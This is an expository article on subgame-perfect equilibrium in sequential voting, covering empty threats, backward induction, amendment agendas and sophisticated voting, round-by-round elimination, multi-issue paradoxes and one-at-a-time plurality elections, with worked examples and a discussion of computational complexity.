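# Subgame-perfect equilibrium in sequential voting and negotiation with strategic voters

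## What subgame-perfect equilibrium means when people vote in stages

Many groups decide in steps. A committee votes on an amendment and then on the bill as amended, a party chooses a nominee who then runs against other parties' nominees, and union members vote on their demands before their negotiators meet the employer. A person's best choice at an early step depends on what she expects to happen later. A committee member who wants to stop a bill may vote for an amendment that she thinks makes it worse, because she expects the amended version to fail.

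Subgame-perfect equilibrium is the standard concept in game theory for predicting the result of a vote held in stages. It is a set of plans, one for each participant, in which nobody can do better by changing only her own plan, either at the start or at any later point the procedure could reach, including points that play never reaches. In its basic form, the prediction also assumes complete information, meaning that everyone knows everyone's preferences and everyone knows that this is so.

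The economist Reinhard Selten introduced the concept in 1965. In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, Selten (1975) restated its purpose, which was to exclude equilibria whose plans make no sense in parts of the game that nobody reaches. The simplest example is an equilibrium that depends on an empty threat. Selten had found that his original definition left some difficulties unresolved, so he proposed a stricter one. Researchers apply the 1965 version, now called "subgame-perfect", to staged voting.

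### An empty threat

Two voters are deciding on a bill. Voter 1 moves first and can either keep the status quo, which ends the matter, or send the bill to voter 2. Voter 2 then either passes the bill or wrecks it by adding a clause that makes it useless to both of them. Voter 1 prefers the bill to the status quo, voter 2 prefers the status quo to the bill, and both rank the wrecked bill last.

Game theorists model voting in stages as an extensive game. *Extensive Games with Perfect Information* (Osborne, 2004) defines such a game by four parts: the players, the complete sequences of actions that can occur, a rule for who moves after each incomplete sequence, and each player's preferences over the complete sequences. A history is the sequence of actions the players have taken so far. A subgame is the part of the game that remains after a history, and the whole game counts as a subgame too.

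A player's strategy specifies an action for every history after which it is her turn. Voter 2 has only one such history here (voter 1 has sent the bill), so her strategy is a single action, "pass" or "wreck". In longer games, a strategy differs from an ordinary plan because it also specifies actions for histories that the player's own earlier choices rule out. For example, the strategy of a legislator who intends to kill a bill in committee must still specify how she would vote on it on the floor. These actions matter because other players' calculations depend on them. Osborne and Rubinstein (2005), in *Extensive Games and Subgame Perfect Equilibrium*, suggest reading them as what the other players believe she would do if she departed from her plan.

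A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, such that no player gets a better result by changing hers alone. With 2 for a voter's best result, 1 for the middle one and 0 for the worst, and voter 1's number first, the bill game looks like this:

| | Voter 2's strategy: pass | Voter 2's strategy: wreck |
|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 sends the bill | bill (2, 1) | wrecked bill (0, 0) |
| Voter 1 keeps the status quo | status quo (1, 2) | status quo (1, 2) |

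There are two Nash equilibria. In one, voter 1 sends the bill and voter 2 passes it. In the other, voter 2's strategy is to wreck any bill she receives, so voter 1 keeps the status quo. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone, because voter 1 would get a wrecked bill and voter 2 already has the outcome she likes best. Voter 2's threat does not hurt her, because she never has to carry it out.

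But if the bill did arrive, voter 2 would be choosing between the bill and a wrecked bill, and she prefers the bill. Voter 1 can see this, so she has no reason to believe the threat. Subgame-perfect equilibrium removes it by applying the Nash test in every subgame. Write O_h(s) for the complete sequence that results when history h has occurred and everyone follows the strategies s from there on, and u_i for player i's payoff. The strategies s* form a subgame-perfect equilibrium if

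u_i(O_h(s*)) ≥ u_i(O_h(r_i, s*_−i))

for every player i, every history h after which i moves, and every other strategy r_i she could use while the rest keep to s*. Nash equilibrium is the same inequality at the start of the game only. After the history "voter 1 has sent the bill", the threat gives voter 2 a payoff of 0 where passing gives 1, and the inequality fails. The only subgame-perfect equilibrium is the one in which the bill passes.

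This result depends on voter 2 being unable to commit in advance. If, before voter 1 moved, she could give a proxy irrevocable instructions to wreck the bill, her threat would be credible and the status quo would survive. But that commitment would add a first move, making it a different game.

### Backward induction and Kuhn's theorem

The reasoning just used is an example of backward induction, which starts with the last decisions in the game and finds the best action at each. It then replaces each of those decisions with its result, which shortens the game by one move, and repeats the process until it reaches the first move.

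Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that every finite game in which the players move one at a time, and each observes everything that has happened before, has a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which nobody randomises. Osborne and Rubinstein prove this by backward induction, using induction on the length of the subgame. If every subgame of at most k moves already has a predicted result, then the player who moves first in a subgame of k + 1 moves knows the result of each of her finitely many actions, and she picks one of the best. The proof must also show that no player could gain by changing her actions at several points. If she could, some profitable change would alter as few of her actions as possible. The last alteration in that change would itself have to be profitable once play reached it, and the construction has already ruled this out.

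Osborne describes two interpretations of subgame-perfect equilibrium. In the first, players know each other's preferences, take each other to be rational, and calculate the equilibrium. In the second, they have played the game many times with changing partners, have made occasional mistakes, and have learned what happens after every history. A one-off vote on a bill fits the first interpretation better, but that interpretation has a difficulty, which the bill game can illustrate.

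Suppose voter 2 receives bills from twenty sponsors in turn, each in voter 1's position and caring only about his own bill. A threat to wreck the last bill is empty, so she passes it. Nothing she does on the nineteenth can then affect the twentieth, so she passes the nineteenth too, and so on back to the first. In the unique subgame-perfect equilibrium, every sponsor sends his bill and she passes all of them. But the strategies must also cover the history in which she has wrecked the first ten bills, and even then the eleventh sponsor expects her to pass his. Osborne and Rubinstein discuss the same structure using a chain store and its local competitors. They find the equilibrium appealing for a small number of rounds, but with many rounds they think it more reasonable for a newcomer who has watched repeated fights to expect another one. So the concept is more convincing for procedures with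 few stages, or where each person acts once, than for long series in which somebody can build a reputation.

### When the prediction is a single winner

Kuhn's theorem shows that a subgame-perfect equilibrium exists, but a game may have several, and they may lead to different results when someone is indifferent. Suppose voter 2 in the bill game does not care whether a bill she receives passes or fails. Once the bill has arrived, "wreck" is as good for her as "pass", so her threat to wreck it is credible. Both the bill and the status quo are then possible equilibrium results, and backward induction does not determine what voter 1 should do.

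Osborne and Rubinstein state that this cannot happen if, whenever one player is indifferent between two complete sequences of actions, all players are. Every player is then indifferent among all the subgame-perfect results. Voting often meets this condition. If voters care only about which option wins and nobody ranks two options equally, a voter is indifferent between two sequences only when they elect the same option, and then every voter is indifferent. The equilibria may differ in who casts which ballot, but they all elect the same option, the equilibrium winner.

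This can fail when ties are broken at random, since a voter who ranks a over b over c might value b exactly as much as a coin toss between a and c. *Equilibria of Plurality Voting with Abstentions* (Desmedt and Elkind, 2018) breaks ties by lot and therefore assumes that no voter values two different sets of tied winners equally.

The definition still applies when several players move at the same time, each knowing all earlier moves. The players' strategies must still form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame. But Kuhn's theorem does not cover these games, because it requires that only one player choose at each stage.

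There may be no equilibrium without randomising. Cleveland, de Keijzer and Polukarov (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategic Behavior in Primary Elections*, give an example with two parties that choose nominees simultaneously. One voter decides the odd party's nominee, a₁ or a₃, and another decides the even party's, a₂ or a₄. The general electorate's preferences form a cycle in which a₁ beats a₂, a₂ beats a₃, a₃ beats a₄ and a₄ beats a₁. Whatever the two nominees are, the voter whose party loses could have won by switching, so no pair is stable. If the odd party had to nominate first and in public, Kuhn's theorem would apply again, and the even party would always win by answering a₁ with a₄ and a₃ with a₂.

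The more common problem is too many equilibria. Meir, Lev and Rosenschein (2014) point out in *A Local-Dominance Theory of Voting Equilibria* that when at least three people vote simultaneously for one candidate each, every candidate wins in some Nash equilibrium, even one whom all voters like least. If everybody votes for her, no single voter can change the result, so nobody has a reason to switch. A small cost of voting removes these equilibria, but not all the odd ones. Desmedt and Elkind describe four voters who all put candidate A far ahead of B and C. Two of them vote for B and two for C, which produces a tie. No one can improve on it alone, because a voter who switches from B to A makes C win.

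When a stage has only two possible results, voting for the one she prefers can never hurt a voter and sometimes helps her. Analysts therefore discard equilibria in which anyone votes for the result they like less. There is no equally simple rule when voters choose among three or more options at once.

### Rules, rankings and sincere votes

A voting rule uses the voters' ballots to choose a winner, while a social welfare function uses them to rank all the options. A team needs the full ranking if it is about to negotiate and may not get its first choice.

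Most common rules are scoring rules, which give points to options by their position on each ballot. Plurality gives one point to the top option. Veto gives one point to every option except the bottom one. x-approval gives one point to each of the top x options, so plurality is 1-approval, and veto with m options is (m − 1)-approval. Borda gives m − 1 points for first place, m − 2 for second, and so on down to 0. A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. Not every group has one, because majority preferences can form a cycle, as they did in the primary example.

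These rules can produce different outcomes even in small groups. Suppose three voters rank a over b over c, and two rank b over c over a.

| Rule | Points for a | Points for b | Points for c | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 3 | 2 | 0 | a |
| Veto | 3 | 5 | 2 | b |
| Borda | 6 | 7 | 2 | b |

Option a is the Condorcet winner because it beats each rival three to two, but Borda elects b. As a social welfare function, Borda gives the group ranking b, a, c, while plurality gives a, b, c.

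These points assume sincere votes, meaning ballots that report true preferences. If one of the three supporters of a writes a, c, b instead, option b drops to 6 points and ties with a. If ties go to a, her false ballot alone changes the winner to her favourite. A strategic voter casts whichever ballot leads to the best final result for her, which may well be the sincere one.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, applies to voting rules that always pick a single winner without using chance, can elect any of at least three options, and do not simply follow one voter's ballot. If voters may hold any ranking, then under every such rule a voter can get a better result from an insincere ballot than from a sincere one in at least one situation.

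Researchers have modeled strategic voting in two ways. In the traditional literature on manipulation, as Desmedt and Elkind describe it, a single manipulator or a group knows the sincere votes of everyone else and adjusts to them. Desmedt and Elkind instead treat strategic voting as unavoidable and let every voter do it. Subgame-perfect equilibrium fits the second approach naturally, but it also applies when a few manipulators face fixed ballots in one stage and a strategic opponent in the next.

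### What a strategic voter has to compute

Suppose that twenty people vote one after another, each for one of three candidates or for none. The last voter's strategy must specify an action for each of the 4¹⁹ (about 275 billion) ways the first nineteen could have acted. Writing that strategy out in full is impractical, even if each action is easy to choose. Elkind (2026), in *Subgame-Perfect Nash Equilibria of Plurality Voting with Abstention*, concludes that computing the equilibrium is not a sensible problem, and asks instead the yes-or-no question of whether a given candidate is among the winners in equilibrium.

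Little is lost by the change, because a voter can still choose her best ballot when her turn comes. For each ballot she could cast, she works out who would win in equilibrium, and then she casts the ballot that leads to the winner she likes most. In the example, she has to work out the winner only four times and doesn't need a table with billions of entries. Voting strategically is therefore easy if finding the equilibrium winner is easy.

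Complexity theory measures the difficulty of a problem by how the number of steps needed to solve it grows with the length of the input. A problem counts as easy if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Harder problems fall into classes according to the form of the question. In the table, φ stands for a condition that a computer can check in polynomial time once all the choices are filled in.

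| Class | Form of the question | Voting example |
|---|---|---|
| NP | Is there an x with φ(x)? | Do ten manipulators have ballots that together elect b? |
| coNP | Does φ(x) hold for every x? | Does b lose whatever the ten do? |
| Second level of the polynomial hierarchy (Σ₂ᵖ) | Is there an x such that φ(x, y) holds for every y? | Can the ten vote so that b wins however ten opponents respond? |
| PSPACE | Is there an x₁ such that for every x₂ there is an x₃ …, with φ at the end? | Can one side secure b when the two sides take many turns? |

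A "yes" answer to an NP problem has a short proof, in this case the ballots, and a "no" answer to a coNP problem has one too. PSPACE can also be defined as the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time, so a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for the whole class. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, NP and coNP lie inside the second level, which lies inside PSPACE. Researchers believe that these classes all differ and that none of them is easy, but they have no proof.

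The model problem for PSPACE is deciding whether a quantified Boolean formula is true. Such a formula is a logical statement about true-or-false variables, with "there exists" or "for all" in front of each variable. It can be treated as a game in which an "exists" player sets her variables to make the formula true, a "for all" player sets his to make it false, and they move in the order in which the variables appear. Changing the order can change whether the formula is true. "For all x there exists a y equal to x" is true because the "exists" player sees x before she picks y, but "there exists a y equal to every x" is false because she has to pick y first. Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer showed in 1973 that this problem is PSPACE-complete.

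This formula game is a finite game with one mover at a time and full observation, and the formula is true exactly when the "exists" player wins in subgame-perfect equilibrium. So finding equilibrium results can be as hard as any problem in PSPACE. For voting procedures with one mover at a time, it is normally no harder than that. The game can be drawn as a tree, with a branch for each action and a winner at the end of each path. A computer can search the tree depth first, following one path to its end, then stepping back one move to try the next action and keeping whichever result is better for the person who moves there. It stores only the current path and one provisional winner for each move on it, and it reuses the memory after finishing a branch. Elkind uses this argument to show that her plurality problem is in PSPACE, and it works for any procedure in which the number of moves is polynomial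 and a computer can quickly list the available actions and determine the final winner.

Running time grows much faster than memory use because the search visits every path. With 20 voters and four possible ballots each, there are about 1.1 trillion paths, and a machine that handles a billion per second needs about 18 minutes. With 40 voters, the memory roughly doubles, but the time rises to about 38 million years.

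A cleverer method may exist for a particular procedure, since ballots are much cruder than logical variables. Proving that none exists (assuming PSPACE-complete problems are hard) requires showing that voters' choices can encode a quantified formula. Elkind has done this for one-at-a-time plurality when each voter may support only candidates near the top of her own ranking, and Cleveland and colleagues report PSPACE-completeness for sequential primaries. Such results describe how difficulty grows with the size of the input, so small cases can still be easy. Desmedt and Elkind observe that in sequential plurality a voter needs to know only how many votes each candidate has so far, not who cast them. For the last of the twenty voters above, this reduces 275 billion histories to 1,540 possible tallies.

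## Committees that vote on one question after another

Committee members usually vote simultaneously, see the result, and then vote on the next question. Kuhn's theorem does not cover simultaneous votes, but the outcome is still easy to predict when every vote is between two options, as is the case for amendments in many legislatures.

### Looking ahead in an amendment vote

Suppose three members are considering a bill. Option a is the bill with an amendment, b is the bill without it, and c is the status quo. The committee first chooses between a and b, and then between the winner and c. Member 1 ranks a over b over c, member 2 ranks b over c over a, and member 3 ranks c over a over b. Majority preferences form a cycle in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by two votes to one.

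If everyone votes sincerely, members 1 and 3 pass the amendment. The amended bill then loses to the status quo, so the result is c.

Members who look ahead start with the second vote, where c would beat a but lose to b. A vote for a in the first vote is therefore in effect a vote for c. Members 1 and 2 prefer b to c, so they reject the amendment and the original bill passes. Member 1 votes against her own favourite because supporting it would leave her with the status quo, which she likes least. Member 3 supports the amendment because adopting it would lead to the bill's defeat.

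According to Martin Osborne's textbook chapter *Sequential pairwise voting* (2025), Robin Farquharson was the first to use game theory to study this kind of strategic behaviour, in a work he completed in 1958 and published in 1969. Political scientists use his term for it, sophisticated voting.

### Ruling out pointless votes

Subgame-perfect equilibrium alone does not predict b. As in a single plurality ballot, no one member can change a unanimous vote, so it is subgame-perfect for all three members to vote for a in both rounds if they would also vote unanimously had b reached the second round. Every option wins in some equilibrium of this kind.

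The usual remedy, as in a single two-way vote, is to discard votes for the result a member likes less. Such votes are weakly dominated, meaning that another strategy never gives the member a worse result, whatever the others do, and sometimes gives her a better one. Without them, c beats a and b beats c in the second round. The first round is then also a choice between two final outcomes, and the same argument leaves b as the only possible result.

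McKelvey and Niemi (1978), in *A multistage game representation of sophisticated voting for binary procedures*, solved games one stage at a time, working back from the end. Hervé Moulin (1979) instead repeatedly deleted weakly dominated strategies from the game as a whole. The two approaches agree when every vote is between two options and nobody is indifferent, but they can differ when a ballot offers more options.

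Osborne describes the solution as the choices of one imaginary player who prefers one option to another whenever a majority does. Her preferences may be cyclic, but she always has a best action because she never chooses between more than two options at once. This requires an odd number of members and no indifference between options. The rest of this section assumes both conditions unless it mentions ties.

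Another remedy is to have members vote aloud, one after another. Suppose three members all prefer x to y. In a secret ballot, a unanimous vote for y is a Nash equilibrium. In a roll call, y cannot win, because the third member would break a tie in favour of x, so the second can secure x by voting for it even if the first has voted for y. Sloth (1990), in *Non-Cooperative Models of Voting*, proved that for a vote between two options, the subgame-perfect results of a roll call are exactly the sophisticated results of a secret ballot. For a fixed agenda with several stages, she proved the same of stationary equilibria, which usually means equilibria where members respond to the choices still open and not to how each member voted earlier.

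Sophisticated voting elects the Condorcet winner, if one exists, under every agenda made up of two-way votes. The Condorcet winner wins any last vote in which it appears, so a majority at the vote before that prefers the branch that leads to it. The same reasoning applies to each earlier vote.

Members normally need to know each other's preferences to vote this way, but an important exception involves single-peaked preferences. Preferences are single-peaked when the options lie on a line and each member likes an option less the further it lies from her favourite in either direction. Suppose a committee is choosing low, medium or high funding for a project. Member 1 prefers low, then medium, then high. Member 2 prefers medium, then high, then low, and member 3 prefers high, then medium, then low. These preferences are single-peaked, and medium is the Condorcet winner.

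Suppose each member votes for the side containing her favourite of the levels still open. If the first vote is between medium and "low or high", members 1 and 3 reject medium, and high then beats low. Member 1 gets her worst result and would have done better to vote for medium. If the first vote is instead between low and "medium or high", members 2 and 3 reject low, and medium then beats high. Andreas Kleiner and Benny Moldovanu proved in 2017 that if preferences are single-peaked and every vote keeps neighbouring options together, as in the second example, voting this way is a subgame-perfect equilibrium and elects the Condorcet winner, even if the members know nothing about each other.

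### What an agenda setter can reach

Without a Condorcet winner, the order of the votes can decide the result. In the bill example, the option that enters last wins if members vote sincerely. If they look ahead, the option that beats the last one wins. A chair who wants a should therefore put a last if members vote sincerely and b last if they look ahead.

In *Uncovered Sets and Sophisticated Voting Outcomes with Implications for Agenda Institutions* (1981), Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast argued that the rules for building an agenda limit what a majority can bring about. The version they published in 1984 contains a quick way to find the sophisticated result of an amendment agenda, in which each new option faces the winner so far. The method works from the option that enters last to the one that enters first, keeping an option only if it beats every option already kept. The final option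 kept wins. With the order a, b, c, the method keeps c, keeps b because b beats c, and drops a because a loses to c, so b wins, as before. With twenty options there are 524,288 possible sequences of results, but the method needs at most 190 comparisons.

The method also shows that the option entering last wins only if it is a Condorcet winner, since the first option found to beat it would stay on the list. This disadvantages the status quo where custom puts it last. Moving an option earlier never hurts it.

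Banks, in *Sophisticated Voting Outcomes and Agenda Control* (1985), worked out exactly which options can win under some amendment order. An option qualifies if it heads a chain in which each member beats all those below it, and no option outside the chain beats everything in it. Researchers now call these options the Banks set. When there is no Condorcet winner, at least three options qualify, so the agenda setter has some choice. But she can never obtain an option if everybody prefers the same alternative to it. Although finding the winner for a given order is easy, Banks saw no simple way to list every option that can win under some order. Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton (2001), in *Equilibrium Agenda Formation*, arrived at the same set by asking which agendas are in equilibrium when the agenda itself is chosen strategically.

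The protection against bad results depends on the type of agenda. Many European and Latin American legislatures use something closer to a successive agenda, although scholars dispute the classification. The members vote on whether to adopt the first option, and if they reject it they vote on the second, and so on. Suppose there are four options and three members with these rankings:

- Member 1: z, w, x, y
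- Member 2: w, x, y, z
- Member 3: x, y, z, w

All three members prefer x to y. Yet sophisticated voting elects y if the committee votes first on whether to accept y, then on whether to accept z, and finally between w and x. In the last vote w would beat x, so rejecting z means getting w. Members 1 and 3 prefer z to w, so z would pass. Rejecting y therefore means getting z, and members 2 and 3 prefer y to z, so y passes. An amendment agenda with the same order would elect w.

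Nicholas Miller showed in 1977 that a setter using successive agendas can obtain any option in the top cycle, the set of options that beat every other option directly or through a chain of majority victories. Here y beats z, z beats w and w beats x, so y is in the top cycle. No agenda of two-way votes can elect an option outside the top cycle.

A setter may have less freedom because the policy in force must enter first and she can choose only the proposals that follow. She can then reach any option that beats the policy in force, or that beats another option that does. Suppose a is the policy in force in the three-option cycle, and she wants b, which would lose to a in a direct vote. She proposes b and then c. Members 1 and 2 prefer b to c, so they vote for b in the first round because a would lose to c in the second.

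In *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* (1987), Peter Ordeshook and Thomas Schwartz found that a setter has more influence, even over strategic voters, when the agenda can be of any type that common parliamentary practice permits, not just an amendment agenda. Some researchers had concluded from results on amendment agendas that strategic voters greatly reduce a setter's power. Ordeshook and Schwartz objected that real agendas, notably in the US Congress, are often of other types.

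### Ballots that remove one option per round

Some committees vote on all the remaining options at once, drop the one with the fewest votes, and repeat until one is left. Conservative members of the British parliament narrowed the field for party leader in roughly this way in 2001 and 2005, before the wider membership chose between the last two. Bag, Sabourian and Winter (2007), in *Sequential Elimination vs. Instantaneous Voting*, call this procedure weakest link voting.

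Here is one of their examples with the committee enlarged to nine. Three members rank the candidates B, A, C, D, three rank them C, A, B, D, and three rank them D, A, C, B. Candidate A is the Condorcet winner but nobody's first choice, so sincere voters eliminate her in the first round.

Strategic voters consider what would happen next. If A stays in, she wins. If she is eliminated, C wins, because C beats both B and D. The opening ballot is therefore, in effect, a choice between A and C. The six members who prefer A to C all vote for A, whatever they think of the other candidates, and she stays in.

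A single plurality ballot does not guarantee this. A unanimous vote for C is an equilibrium, and no member's vote is weakly dominated, because a vote for C could decide a close race against the candidate that member likes least.

The general proof also works backwards. Suppose a Condorcet winner would win from any later round it reached. If the committee drops it now, some other option will win, and a majority prefers the Condorcet winner to that option. For each member of this majority, voting for the Condorcet winner is the only choice that is not weakly dominated, and an option with a majority of the votes cannot come last. The proof also assumes that members' behaviour in a round depends only on which options remain. Otherwise the eventual winner after an elimination might depend on the exact votes cast, which could give members other reasons for voting as they do. The assumption is unnecessary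 if the committee announces only which option has dropped out. Bag and colleagues require at least 2k − 1 voters for k options, or seven for four options, to ensure that an equilibrium of this kind exists.

The same result holds for round-by-round versions of Borda and approval voting. It fails for veto, where each member votes against one option and the option with the most votes against it is eliminated. To save an option under veto, a majority may have to agree on which other option to vote against.

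The result also fails under small changes to the weakest link rule. The exhaustive ballot, which Bag and colleagues say the Olympic movement uses to choose host cities, adds a provision that any option with a majority in any round wins immediately. In the nine-member example, this gives a supporter of B a reason to vote for B in the first round, because her vote might complete a majority. If everyone votes sincerely for that reason, A receives no votes and drops out, and no single member could have prevented this by changing her vote. The result can also fail under a runoff that drops all but two options at once.

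When there is no Condorcet winner, round-by-round elimination always elects an option in the top cycle, as Bag, Sabourian and Winter (2009) state in *Multi-stage voting, sequential elimination and Condorcet consistency*. With more than three options, there may still be another option that everybody prefers to the one elected.

### Several yes-or-no issues in turn

Often a committee has several separate issues to settle and decides them one by one. The issues may still be connected, for instance through a shared budget. Xia, Conitzer and Lang (2011), in *Strategic Sequential Voting in Multi-Issue Domains and Multiple-Election Paradoxes*, give the example of three residents who vote first on a swimming pool and then on a tennis court:

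| Resident | 1st choice | 2nd choice | 3rd choice | 4th choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | both | court only | pool only | neither |
| 2 | pool only | both | court only | neither |
| 3 | court only | neither | pool only | both |

If the pool passes, residents 2 and 3 will reject the court, so only the pool is built. If the pool fails, all three will vote for the court. The vote on the pool is therefore a choice between "pool only" and "court only". Residents 1 and 3 prefer "court only", so the pool fails. Resident 1 votes against the pool even though she would like one whether or not there is a court. Sincere voting would have produced "pool only".

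With p issues there are 2ᵖ possible outcomes, and the backward solution works like a knockout tournament. Each outcome is first compared with the one that differs from it only on the last issue. The winners are then paired according to the second-to-last issue, and so on back to the first issue, where the last two outcomes are compared. This takes 2ᵖ − 1 comparisons, which is few relative to the length of the members' full rankings but more than a million for twenty issues.

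Dean Lacy and Emerson Niou showed in 2000 that separate votes on several issues can produce an outcome near the bottom of everyone's ranking. Part of the trouble is that voters do not know how the other issues will turn out. But Xia and colleagues proved that voting in sequence with complete information and full foresight does not cure it, and there are similar paradoxes when members cast ballots singly. The table gives their worst cases:

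| Issues | Possible outcomes | Voters sufficient for the example | Winner's highest place on any ranking, from the bottom | Outcomes everyone prefers to the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 9 | 3rd | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 51 | 4th | 17 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 201 | 7th | 969 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 801 | 12th | 1,048,366 |

This can happen because the winner of a ten-issue sequence has to win only ten comparisons. A different bare majority can support it each time, so a typical member needs to prefer it to only about half of its ten opponents. Most other outcomes are never compared with it because they lose earlier in the tournament. The result cannot be any worse, because more than half of the members prefer the winner in each of the ten comparisons. Someone must therefore prefer it to at least six opponents and rank it seventh from the bottom or higher. The theorem concerns the worst possible preferences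 and does not show how often committees come close to them.

Changing the order of the issues may help in some cases, but not in all. Xia and colleagues constructed preferences for which the same bad outcome wins under every order. This outcome beats each outcome that differs from it on exactly one issue, and each of those beats all the remaining outcomes. Whatever the order, the bad outcome is therefore compared only with outcomes it beats. For ten issues, the construction needs at least 2,048 voters, all of whom rank the winner among their bottom twelve outcomes.

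For other preferences, the order of the votes can change the outcome. With four or more issues, there are preferences for which every possible outcome wins under some order. A chair who knew that the members had these preferences and controlled only the order of four votes could obtain any of the sixteen outcomes.

### Preferences that limit the damage

The problem is milder if every member's preferences are separable, meaning that what she wants on each issue does not depend on the others. Strategic voting then produces the same outcome as sincere voting, whatever the order of the issues. In the worst case with ten issues, though, even the member who likes the winning outcome best ranks it somewhere between 32nd and 64th from the bottom of the 1,024 possible outcomes.

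Lexicographic preferences give stronger protection. A member with these preferences always cares more about an earlier issue than about all later issues together, so she has no reason to sacrifice an early issue for a later one, and sincere voting is best for her. Even in the worst case with ten issues, at least one member ranks the winner 256th or better, and at least half of the members rank it in the top half.

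Strategic voting can lead to an outcome that is bad for everyone even when each member's wishes on an issue depend only on issues already decided. The residents satisfy this condition when the pool comes first, since each of them either wants a pool or does not, whatever happens to the court. Members can then vote sincerely without guessing about later votes, and if they do, the worst case is as mild as with separable preferences. If they vote strategically, the worst case is almost as bad as with no restriction on preferences. With ten issues, the winner may rank no higher than tenth from the bottom for any member.

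For strategic voters, the reverse order works better. Suppose that each member's wishes on an issue depend only on issues that come later. Wishes on the last issue then depend on no other issue, so everyone can predict its result from the start. They can then predict the result of the second-to-last issue, and so on back to the first. Xia and colleagues proved that strategic voting in this order gives the same outcome as sincere voting in the opposite order. If the residents vote on the court first, they all know that the pool will pass by two votes to one. The court vote becomes a choice between "both" and "pool only". Residents 2 and 3 reject the court, so the residents get only the pool, as they would have by voting sincerely with the pool first.

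## Plurality elections in which voters cast ballots one at a time

A roll call between two options gives the majority what it wants, but the outcome is less predictable with three or more candidates. Desmedt and Elkind studied such roll calls under plurality rule, with abstention allowed, in a paper that first appeared in 2010. They had in mind votes in the US Congress, elections in large countries where people in the west may know the eastern results before they vote, and US primaries, which take several months.

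In this model, each voter has one turn to vote for a single candidate or abstain. Everyone knows the order of voting, sees all earlier ballots and knows everyone's preferences, so later voters learn nothing new about the candidates from earlier votes. The candidate with the most votes wins, and if several tie for the most, each of them has an equal chance of winning.

Because of the lottery, a ranking does not fully describe a voter's preferences. Someone who ranks A over B over C might or might not prefer B for certain to an even chance of A or C. Desmedt and Elkind therefore have each voter give every candidate a number, and they value a tie at the average of the tied candidates' numbers. If a voter gives A 10 points, B 6 and C 0, a tie between A and C is worth 5 to her, so she prefers B, and they call her a centrist voter. If she gave B only 4 points, she would prefer the tie, and they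 would call her a top-bottom voter.

Voters also slightly prefer abstaining to voting, but never enough to accept a worse result. A voter therefore votes only if this gets her a better result than abstaining. Everyone's worst outcome is that nobody votes. If all seven members of a committee have the same favourite, for example, the first six abstain and the seventh elects that candidate with a single vote.

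### Two candidates

With two candidates, a voter can find her best ballot by adding the votes each candidate has received so far to the number of that candidate's supporters who will vote after her. A supporter of A votes for A if the totals are equal, because her vote turns a tie into a victory, or if A is one behind, because her vote turns a defeat into a tie. Otherwise she abstains. B's supporters follow the same rule with the candidates exchanged.

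The table applies the rule to three supporters of A and two of B, with a dash for an abstention:

| Voters' favourites, in order of voting | Ballots | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, A, B, A | A, –, –, –, – | A wins 1–0 |
| A, A, B, B, A | A, A, –, –, – | A wins 2–0 |
| A, A, A, B, B | A, A, A, –, – | A wins 3–0 |
| B, B, A, A, A | –, –, –, –, A | A wins 1–0 |

In the first row, the first voter counts two later supporters for each side, so she votes. The second voter then counts three for A (one vote already cast and two later supporters) and one for B. His vote would not change the result, so he abstains.

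To see why this rule is an equilibrium, let D be A's votes so far plus A's supporters who have not yet had their turn, minus the same sum for B. After the last ballot, D equals A's lead. An A supporter who votes for A leaves D unchanged, because her vote replaces her in the count of remaining supporters. If she abstains, D falls by one, and if she votes for B, it falls by two. B's supporters can only leave D unchanged or raise it.

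If D is positive, A's supporters can keep it positive to the end by voting whenever it is 1, whatever B's supporters do. If D is negative, B's supporters can likewise keep it negative. If D is 0, each side can prevent the other from winning outright, so the result is a tie. Since D starts as the number of A's supporters minus the number of B's, the candidate with more supporters wins regardless of the order in which people vote.

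The order does affect the winner's vote total. Desmedt and Elkind proved that the loser gets no votes and that the winner gets at least one vote and at most one more than the number of the loser's supporters. Every total in that range occurs under some order. Suppose 60 people support A and 40 support B. If A's supporters all vote first, the first 19 abstain because enough other A supporters will vote after them, and the remaining 41 vote. If B's supporters all vote first, everyone except the last voter abstains, and A wins 1–0. If each candidate has 50 supporters, all 100 people vote in any order.

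Someone who controls the voting order could influence how large a mandate the winner appears to have. But the winner's vote total is a poor measure of their support. For example, a candidate with 99 supporters and one opponent gets at most two votes. Turnout in real roll calls is much higher, presumably because legislators have other reasons to vote, such as showing their constituents where they stand.

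Voting in sequence also makes the outcome more predictable. If the five people in the table voted simultaneously, with the same small cost, there would be no equilibrium without randomising. B's supporters would abstain rather than vote for a losing candidate. A would then need only one vote, so A's other supporters would abstain too. But one of B's supporters could then force a tie by voting, which would lead another of A's supporters to vote.

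### Three candidates and a cycle

With three candidates, the voting order can change the winner. Suppose three voters each value their first choice at 10 points, their second at 6 and their third at 0. Voter 1 ranks A over B over C, voter 2 ranks B over C over A, and voter 3 ranks C over A over B. They vote in that order.

Voter 1 cannot get A elected by voting for A. If voter 2 then voted for B, voter 3 could vote for C and produce a three-way tie, worth 5.33 to her, or vote for A and make A win, worth 6. She would vote for A, whom voter 2 likes least, so voter 2 votes for C instead. Voter 3 also votes for C, and C wins, which is the worst result for voter 1.

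If voter 1 instead votes for B, voter 2 also votes for B, and B wins however voter 3 votes. This gives voter 1 her second choice, and no other ballot would give her a better result. If she abstained, B and C would tie, and if she voted for C, C would win.

The same reasoning applies if the voters keep their preferences but rotate their places in the order:

| First voter | Second voter | Third voter | Ballots | Winner |
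|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | B, C, A | C, A, B | B, B, – | B |
| B, C, A | C, A, B | A, B, C | C, C, – | C |
| C, A, B | A, B, C | B, C, A | A, A, – | A |

In every row, the second voter's favourite wins and the third voter gets her worst result. Voting last gives her no advantage because the first two voters have already backed the same candidate.

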